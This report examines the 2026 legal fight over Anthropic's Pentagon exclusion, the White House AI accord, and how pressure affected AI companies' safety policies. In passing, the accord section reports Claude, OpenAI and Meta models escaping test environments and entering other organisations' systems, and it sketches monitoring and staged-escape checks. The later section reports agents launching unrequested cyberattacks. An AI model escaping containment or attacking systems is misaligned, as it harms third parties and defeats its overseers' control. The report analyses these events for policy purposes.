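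Hegseth had also attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric," its "virtue-signaling" and its "Silicon Valley ideology." The majority read these words as anger about the refusal, but a judge could also read them as anger about Anthropic's public statements. They were probably both. If so, the legal question is whether Hegseth would have excluded a company that refused the clause politely and in private. The February ultimatum suggests that he would have, but the lack of any earlier document about a supply chain risk suggests that the public fight mattered too.

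Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority thought it significant that Anthropic had expressed concern about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy. This fits badly with the finding on speech, because if criticizing a strategy is evidence that a company is a risk, then Anthropic's speech did help to cause its exclusion.

Henderson's dissent dealt only with the statute, so no judge in Washington has yet accepted Anthropic's constitutional arguments. The majority ended by warning that an overly restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation, while an unrestricted one might invent targets. It said that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance these dangers. That is a good argument for their authority over the armed forces, but it is less helpful in deciding whether Congress meant them to use this particular statute to exercise it.

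### The two rulings compared

| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252: an "adversary" may "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Section 4713: "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Record | "Slim," with nothing to support a fear of sabotage | "Ample support" in Claude's training, its past refusals and the dispute over a military operation |
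| Deference | Not even great deference could save the designation | The Pentagon's view of security risks deserves extra deference |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Causation | Officials were punishing Anthropic for its public statements | Officials were responding to a refused contract term |
| Result | Lin cancelled the designation and the wider bans | The exclusion from Pentagon work stays in force |

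The rulings on the two statutes can both be correct, because Congress worded them differently. The findings on speech are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, in the same dispute, so he is unlikely to have had a retaliatory motive for only one of them.

The government could keep Anthropic out of defence work as long as one of its two designations remained in force. But the Washington judges did not restore the wider bans that Lin had struck down, so Anthropic could still sell to everyone else.

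### What contractors have to do

The ban binds companies through their contracts, most often through a standard clause called FAR 52.204-30. The ruling itself imposed no duty on any contractor. When there is an exclusion order, the clause requires contractors to check a database and meet reporting deadlines, and it forbids them to supply or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract." The Pentagon can also name Anthropic in a change to an existing contract, or ask a contractor to certify that it doesn't use Claude.

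An engineering firm might write radar software for the Pentagon and also design equipment for airlines. Its programmers would be barred from using Claude on the radar code but could use it on the airline work. It is less clear whether the personnel department could use a scheduling program that includes Claude to assign staff to both projects. National Law Review raises this kind of problem and predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic's products altogether because the boundary is so uncertain.

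The certificates also create a risk for contractors. The requests have come in many forms, and some contractors may never have asked which AI model their software suppliers use. A company that signs a broad statement and later finds Claude in a supplier's product has told the government something false. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as still in force despite the California ruling and to check the scope of anything they sign carefully.

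The government had described the other designation much more narrowly. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal alert on the California case, reports the Justice Department as saying that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. A contractor would be unwise to rely on that concession now, because the Pentagon's order under Section 4713 bars contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.

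The ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026). Lin's ruling gave a company a legal reason to explain its safety limits in public, but in Washington Anthropic's explanations did not help it under the statute.

### Whether the Pentagon still uses Claude

The government had told Lin that it would finish removing Claude by September 30. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He was saying that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude for its main military work,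 but his wording does not rule out office work or cyber defence research. In May he had described Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, as a separate matter for the whole government.

Michael also told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid using its software to develop weapons or manage a battlefield. This complaint is much broader than the one in court. But RedState, which supports the Pentagon, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed.

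### The request for rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider the case. Its petition makes four arguments, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out:

- The majority's definition gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even if they have shown no hostility.
- Hegseth claimed urgency in "a single conclusory sentence," and the majority was wrong to call the missing notice harmless.
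- The Constitution required notice before the exclusion.
- The majority ignored Hegseth's own words about Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, which a California judge had treated as direct evidence of retaliation.

The first argument is the most likely to succeed, because Henderson has already written an opinion that other judges could adopt and the definition affects every company that sells technology to the government. The second is narrower but also strong. A court could use it to send the exclusion back to the Pentagon without ruling on AI or free speech.

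Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the request, along with other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The America First Policy Institute opposed it, pointing to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government filed its opposition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to accept, because this is the first ruling to apply the statute to an American company's safety restrictions.

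Appeals courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing by the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the judges are willing to do this, but not how often they decline. A majority of the active judges must vote for a rehearing. Democratic presidents appointed most of them, but that does not guarantee Anthropic the votes. In early December the full court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*. Four judges said that later government disclosures had made the facts behind that ruling out of date, so the refusal is an imperfect guide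 to Anthropic's case.

The court had apparently not ruled on Anthropic's request for a rehearing by early December 2026. If it agrees, it will normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion will continue unless the judges also suspend it. If it refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

Congress could end the argument over "manipulate" by adding a few words about hostile intent to the definition. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, but that bill is about incident reporting.

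## The September 2026 White House accord and the chief executives who signed it

Seven weeks after Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, Dario Amodei went to the White House to discuss the company's newest model. By the end of September he had dined alone with the president. Two days after that dinner, he and five other technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which Trump also signed. These executives were dealing with Trump over AI safety, whereas law firms and chipmakers had bargained with him over clients, grants and export licences.

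### The talks over Mythos

The contacts resumed because the government wanted Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Axios reported that officials feared hackers could use such models to break into the US financial system, though companies and agencies could use Mythos to strengthen their defences first.

On April 17, 2026, nine days after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The administration wanted wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Both sides called the meeting productive, and Anthropic listed AI safety among the priorities it shared with the government. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said "I have no idea," according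 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

A White House official said the government would need time to evaluate any new technology before using it, according to AP's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* predicted that any deal would leave out the Pentagon and go through civilian agencies. Judge Lin's March injunction had already freed those agencies to deal with Anthropic, and such a deal would not have required Hegseth to reverse himself.

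The talks continued into the summer, but relations did not improve for long. Axios described a year in which they repeatedly improved and then quickly got worse.

### The regulator that Trump did not create

That summer, officials were also considering a plan that could have limited every leading AI company. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published an essay proposing an industry-backed body to set standards. The White House version would have examined advanced models for risks before release. Officials compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision.

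In mid-August they presented the plan to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump then called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said he opposed the plan, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. Another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg asked only that the regulator's members share Trump's light-touch approach. In an August essay, Zuckerberg argued that delaying a model's release by even a month would seriously endanger America's lead over China.

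David Sacks proposed a weaker alternative, a voluntary association like the film industry's, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Industry would have run either body, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. The important difference was that Hassabis wanted someone outside the company to examine a model before the public could use it.

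Elon Musk and Jensen Huang also spoke to Trump separately against the regulator, according to a Forbes report summarised in TVN24's *Bez zmian. Ta trójka miała przekonać Trumpa*. The three men worried that the regulator would entrench the lead of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. This concern is reasonable, because delays do the most harm to companies that are behind, but it also matches their commercial interests. By mid-September Trump had done nothing to set up the regulator.

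### Dinner with the president

On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Trump rejected the idea in a series of posts, one of which named Amodei. Trump's allies then sent the White House talking points about Amodei's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Let’s go and let’s win”: Trump dined with Anthropic’s Amodei* that a separate hostile brief, of unknown origin, accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and cited the Pentagon dispute as evidence that he did not trust the president.

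Amodei also missed a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, because of a scheduling conflict. Other AI executives sat close to Trump at the event. Afterwards Trump personally invited Amodei to dinner, a source told Axios. It was their first one-on-one meeting. Months earlier, some people had advised against one because, in a senior official's words, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

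Trump and Amodei had a private dinner on Sunday, September 27, two days after the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work. Trump had said that afternoon that they would discuss Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that his own view was "Let's go and let's win." Neither side released details, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). If Amodei tried to change Trump's mind about slowing down, he apparently failed. The following Tuesday, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI's growth.

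### Zuckerberg's draft and the six signatures

The Accord also began at the state dinner for Xi, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that their conversation gave Zuckerberg the idea. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives, whom Huang helped persuade to support it. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

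Recent accidents had given the companies a reason to act. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The day before the White House meeting, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns.

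Trump hosted the executives for lunch on September 29. Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai signed the Accord. Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. Sam Altman was giving a speech at an OpenAI product event that day.

Several guests at the lunch with the president did not sign, so signing was evidently not a condition of attending. Hindustan Times lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. The heads of the chipmaker Broadcom and the security company Palo Alto Networks were there too, according to Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella*. A commitment about training advanced models has little to do with most of these companies, but Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, and it is unclear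 why they did not sign.

### The four layers

The Accord's text fits on one page, and the signatures are on another. It makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and calls for four "layers of controls and audits." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of all four layers.

| Layer | What the company promises | What the text leaves open |
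|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure it doesn't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which results would be bad enough to stop a release |
| Internal checking team | To give a team the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can overrule the people building the model |
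| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, how much access they get, and who sees their findings |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the process, receive reports from all the others, and make sure the company fixes any problems | What the committee must do if managers disagree |

The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Suppose a company is testing a new model's hacking skills on a closed network, and the model gets onto the internet. Under the first layer, the company's monitoring should detect this and stop it. The internal team should already have checked that the monitoring works, perhaps by staging an escape. The outside auditor independently repeats some of those checks, and the board committee hears about the incident and finds out whether anyone has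 fixed the gap.

Banks have used a similar arrangement for decades, because people who profit from taking a risk are bad judges of it. The board committee may be the most useful part, because managers will find it harder to bury a safety warning if safety staff report to a committee of directors. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

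Directors can be more independent at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so directors who object to one of his decisions can't count on other shareholders to support them.

### What the Accord does not require

A company that ignores the Accord faces no penalty under it. The text names no auditors and does not require a company to publish an audit or show it to the government. The September document also set no deadlines. A signer that misled the public about its safeguards could still be penalized under ordinary consumer protection or securities law, but for the deception rather than for lacking safeguards.

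The largest gap in the Accord is that an auditor judges whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what it intends. If a developer builds a filter to block complete instructions for making a nerve agent, but not partial help, the auditor can confirm that the filter does exactly that without judging whether partial help is too dangerous to allow. Financial auditors apply accounting rules that the company didn't write. No equivalent rules exist yet for AI models, though the signers promised to meet regularly to develop standards.

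The Accord's list of dangers does not include mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Signing it therefore did not require Amodei to give up Anthropic's limits on either use, or Trump to accept them.

### Four descriptions of one page

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and said he might appoint a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise," according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. When asked why the rules were not tougher, he said the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

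Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Zuckerberg called the Accord a significant step and said it was not meant to be the only one. Amodei called it "a start" but told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion."

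These descriptions are compatible with the text, which says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei can cite that sentence when he asks for legislation, while Sacks can point out that "may" doesn't commit anyone to it.

### The December deadlines

On December 3, 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six signers to discuss how to carry out the Accord. Reuters lists the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

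- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance with the Accord.

This was real progress, because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor. But the deadlines only require the teams and committees to exist, and don't cover what they find. The auditors may also start work a month before the companies have to settle the standards. Some signers did some of these things before September, so they may have to change little to meet the deadlines.

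The White House added that the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may be correct, but a company that privately disagreed would have had a strong incentive to keep quiet while officials were reviewing its progress on the Accord.

### Safety policy written by the companies

The case for engagement starts with how little the administration had offered before the accord. In February it blacklisted a company that insisted on two safety limits, and in September the president rejected any slowdown. He then signed a document that treats alignment as a problem companies have to monitor, with outside auditors and independent directors checking the work. Companies were able to write most of it because Zuckerberg and Huang had the president's attention.

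Although the accord is voluntary, a safety researcher who wants more time to test a model can now cite a promise that the chief executive made in the White House. If Congress later turns the four layers into law, the signers will struggle to argue that the requirements are unworkable, because they publicly called the same steps "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone."

Critics say the problem is that the companies wrote the accord themselves. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The order of events supports the critics' view. In August, Trump was considering a body that would examine models before release. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk objected, and Trump did not create it. About six weeks after his call with Trump, Zuckerberg had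 drafted a replacement that left each company in charge of its own checks.

Trump had let the plan for a regulator stall before Zuckerberg thought of the Accord, so the Accord did not kill it. The regulator might not have been strict anyway, since industry would have funded and run it. But the Accord gave the administration an answer when people asked what it was doing about AI safety, which made it easier to do nothing more. It did not stop signers from calling for more, though. In November both Amodei and OpenAI's leaders proposed firmer limits on AI development, and Amodei wanted Congress to make his binding.

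The Accord's dependence on the president is a more serious weakness. Because the text has no measurable standard, his officials can praise or criticise almost any signer's compliance. They could reject a company's audit because the company had displeased the White House for some other reason. No official is known to have used the Accord in this way, but a law with published standards and a right of appeal would make such retaliation much harder.

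A future president may also have no interest in the Accord. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023, and 16 companies had signed them by the time Trump won the 2024 election. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only a handful of the companies said they would keep the commitments when asked, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article also cites an earlier MIT Technology Review assessment, which found some progress on testing and cybersecurity but said companies had more to do on public reporting. The Accord asks mainly for more internal work and for very little public reporting.

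The Accord is probably better than no commitment but worse than the plan that preceded it. The case for engagement will look much stronger if an auditor's objection delays the release of a profitable model in 2027.

### What the president's respect was worth

On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Trump told reporters, "I have a lot of respect for Dario." NDTV Profit (2026) describes this as a shift in tone, and it was a large one, since Trump had publicly insulted the company's staff in February. But on November 18, government lawyers had urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, and the Pentagon's exclusion of the company remained in force.

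Trump could probably end the exclusion by telling Hegseth to withdraw it, since the court ruled only that Hegseth was allowed to impose it. It isn't publicly known whether Amodei has asked Trump to do this. Praising a successful American company is easy for the president, but to lift the exclusion he would have to overrule his defense secretary on a decision the administration had just successfully defended in court. He would also be conceding that a supplier can refuse the all-lawful-uses clause and still sell to the armed forces.

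Axios called a private meeting with Trump "priceless for any company." For Amodei, the better relationship brought an invitation, a seat at the lunch and kinder words. It may also have made new sanctions less likely, though there is no way to verify that. It did not change the president's position on slowing AI development or reopen Pentagon work to Claude.

Zuckerberg and Huang got more from their access, partly because their request was easier to grant. Trump only had to decide not to create the regulator. Amodei wanted new limits on a technology that Trump was determined to speed up. That would have required Trump to change his mind and then persuade Congress or his own agencies to act.

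Even Zuckerberg and Huang's favour with the White House had limits. In early November, Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections after many voters had turned against AI and data centres during the campaign. The White House then cancelled a technology panel that was to include both men, according to *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026).

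## Whether pressure changed companies' safety policies

Anthropic was the only AI company that publicly refused the Pentagon's all-lawful-uses clause, which suggests that pressure from the administration affected what its competitors would sign. The pressure had much less visible effect on what the companies said about AI safety. By the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits on their own industry, although the president had already rejected a slowdown. Competitors, investors, and repeated incidents of their models breaking into other people's computers could also have influenced the companies.

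### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic's executives estimated the damage in sworn statements when the company sued in March 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* lists their figures, some much firmer than others.

| What Anthropic stood to lose | Amount | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a financial technology company's contract | Cut from $10 million to $5 million | The customer made the change and blamed the dispute |
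| Another contract | $15 million | The customer paused it |
| Deals under negotiation with financial institutions | About $180 million in all | The dispute disrupted the talks, but they might have resumed |
| Sales through a partner that dropped Claude for a Food and Drug Administration project | More than $100 million | The partner did switch, but the sum was expected future business |
| Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | A forecast that included contracts Anthropic did not yet have |
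| All expected public sector business | More than $500 million a year | A forecast of what might shrink or disappear if defence contractors cut ties |
| Total revenue in 2026 | Several billion dollars | A forecast that depended on how broadly customers read the ban |

The $5 million cut is the best evidence in the table because the customer gave its reason. Business Standard's *Anthropic tells judge billions of dollars at stake* also reports that a drug company asked to shorten its contract by ten months. The forecast of billions assumed that all the restrictions would stay in force, which Judge Lin's March injunction prevented.

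Investors also had more than $60 billion at risk in Anthropic, half of it invested in February, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

Anthropic's quarterly revenue still more than tripled during 2026, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, according to Big Technology's *Eight Thoughts On Anthropic’s IPO (And What Comes Next)*. By the end of October, revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The half-billion dollars of public sector business the company had feared losing would be about 0.6% of that.

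Anthropic might have grown faster without the blacklisting, but it could clearly afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. A start-up that earned most of its money from defence work might have failed before any court ruled.

Anthropic went public on November 19. It raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each and Microsoft took $1 billion. All three had agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so they evidently did not expect to suffer for investing in a company the Pentagon had excluded. But Google had promised some of the money earlier, and all three sell Anthropic chips or computing power.

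### Fear, tact and silence

In a heading of her August ruling, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the government's measures had chilled speech. Her evidence was mostly about fear of what might happen next. She cited trade associations whose members worried about facing similar sanctions without any findings or process, and the brief from OpenAI and Google employees. Both groups were speaking in public court filings, so they at least had not gone quiet. The test for retaliation did not require Lin to find anyone who had.

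The government did little to reduce the fear. At the first hearing, on March 10, Anthropic's lawyer asked officials to promise not to retaliate further before the next hearing. James Harlow, representing the Justice Department, said he was "not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue."

Silence is hard to measure because executives who decide not to criticise the president usually leave no record of it. They may be afraid, but they may also agree with the policy or think their shareholders would prefer them to stay out of politics. A survey could help only if executives trusted it to keep their answers anonymous, and some may not know whether they are being tactful or fearful. Reuters avoided this problem when it studied law firms by checking which ones had changed the diversity pages on their websites. This method would work less well for AI companies because they rewrite their safety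 policies often and for many reasons.

Leaks occasionally show what an executive says in private, as with Amodei's February memo to staff. According to Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital, Amodei was right about why the administration disliked Anthropic but chose a terrible time to say it. His apology a week later may have been sincere, but he was trying to save a deal with the Pentagon, so he had a strong reason to apologise either way.

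Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that even officials and lawmakers who support AI wish the founders would "shut up and just build their products" safely. In October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary." The letter did not silence Amodei, who published another 4,000 words on the dangers of AI the following month. It is much harder to know whether it discouraged less prominent executives from speaking publicly.

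### What Anthropic kept and what it changed

Anthropic kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons through the ultimatum, the ban and its defeat in Washington. This is the strongest evidence of independence in the dispute, because Anthropic knew the penalty for keeping them.

Anthropic weakened a different commitment on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not keep the risks acceptably low. It replaced that promise with a more conditional one.

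The Pentagon was demanding freedom to use the models Anthropic had already built. The timing looks suspicious, but nothing in the published negotiations concerns a pause in training.

Competition is a better explanation. In a June report quoted by Philstar (2026), Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. Investors may have mattered too. They had just provided about $30 billion, and a company that might have to stop developing its product is a risky investment. Anthropic may also have come to believe that its old promise would not make anyone safer.

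In The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*, Amodei defends Anthropic's record by saying that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying its Mythos models. Anthropic also told investors that it had paused training a new flagship model for more than a month over security concerns. The company still slows down sometimes, but it has given itself more freedom to decide when.

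Anthropic lobbied for stricter rules after the blacklisting. In June 2025, Amodei had asked for a national transparency standard that would require companies to publish their safety testing plans, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later, he wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models and a government agency to be able to block dangerous ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described political institutions as slow.

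The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei said Mythos had changed his mind. He thought that until then nobody had understood the risks well enough to write precise rules. This explanation is believable, because Mythos had alarmed the White House as well. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) notes that it and OpenAI were renewing their safety pledges just as both filed their first papers for a listing. Anthropic did not become quieter about regulation, if that was what the administration had hoped for.

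The most likely example of a concession came in October 2026, when Anthropic proposed a federal safety bill that would have overridden (or "preempted") some state AI laws. Amodei had publicly fought a Republican attempt at preemption in 2025. Curi reports that a senior policy official at Anthropic soon backed away from parts of the bill.

Anthropic says it has only ever opposed preemption that would not replace state laws with rigorous federal rules. This is consistent with Amodei's complaint in 2025 that Congress wanted to stop the states without any federal plan. The bill could have been a concession to the administration or an ordinary trade to get a law through Congress. Either way, by the end of November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

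### How the other companies moved

Sam Altman's views on regulation seem to have followed the political climate more closely, at least until 2026. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, with Trump in office, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Competition from China may also have contributed to the shift, since DeepSeek had shown in the meantime that it could come close to the best American models.

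Altman then moved back towards limits without any encouragement from Trump. In July 2026 he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a letter from 1,134 AI company employees, including Amodei. The signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

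New evidence of risk probably explains much of this. That summer, AI agents in a project involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

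Supporting regulation had also become less of a challenge to the White House, because executives who proposed federal oversight that summer were asking for a more orderly version of what officials were already doing. By mid-July, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all published detailed proposals within five weeks of each other. Axios noted that the government had intervened twice in the same period to restrict or delay access to advanced models.

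Microsoft took a clearer risk, because the government is an important customer. In March it filed a court brief asking Lin to block the measures against Anthropic. It argued mainly on commercial grounds, warning that suppliers would have to spend heavily to remove Claude and that some might find no substitute. Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic, so it was protecting an investment. But the brief is good evidence that a large contractor was still willing to publicly oppose the Pentagon when its own business was at stake.

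Elon Musk's position is less clear. In August he had told Trump he opposed an AI regulator. When Amodei called for slower development in September, Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse any particular policy. He also had a business reason to be friendly. Anthropic had been renting one of his data centres since the spring, and he had begun to praise the company, according to thezvi's *AI #167*.

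Mark Zuckerberg and the president already agreed that a regulator should not hold up new models, so Zuckerberg did not need to change his mind. If a company wants what the administration wants, its public statements can't show whether it would have resisted pressure.

### The proposals of November and December

The AI companies spoke out together on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, describes their leaders' proposals. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The two warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be "beyond our control." Hassabis supported a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business,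 said there was "no path forward without regulation."

Competitors OpenAI and Anthropic discussed technical details of a limit on AI capability that the president had not asked for. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's power by how well it predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). On December 4 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's results on that measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

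Amodei proposed the most detailed law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts:

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Assess a new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents | A company could satisfy the law with a report that reveals little |
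| Testing and audits | Let agencies or licensed outsiders test for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for loss of control; regulators could block a model | Officials could misuse the power to block |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside inspectors access like an employee's | Companies also want to protect trade secrets |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work | Somebody has to define "much more capable" |
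| Pacing | Stop at set levels of capability until safety has improved to match | Amodei gave no levels |

He also wanted companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the new law.

The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts it would be strict enough. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its real decisions. He also says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given outside evaluators the full employee-like access it promised.

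Others thought the approach was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable."

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, without waiting for a law to require it. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up some speed, but Amodei described such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and the company can end them whenever it likes.

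### Sacks and the case against the companies

When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, David Sacks told them to "go ahead." In a post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field so clearly that they set the pace, and that they could slow down without asking anyone if their unreleased models frightened them.

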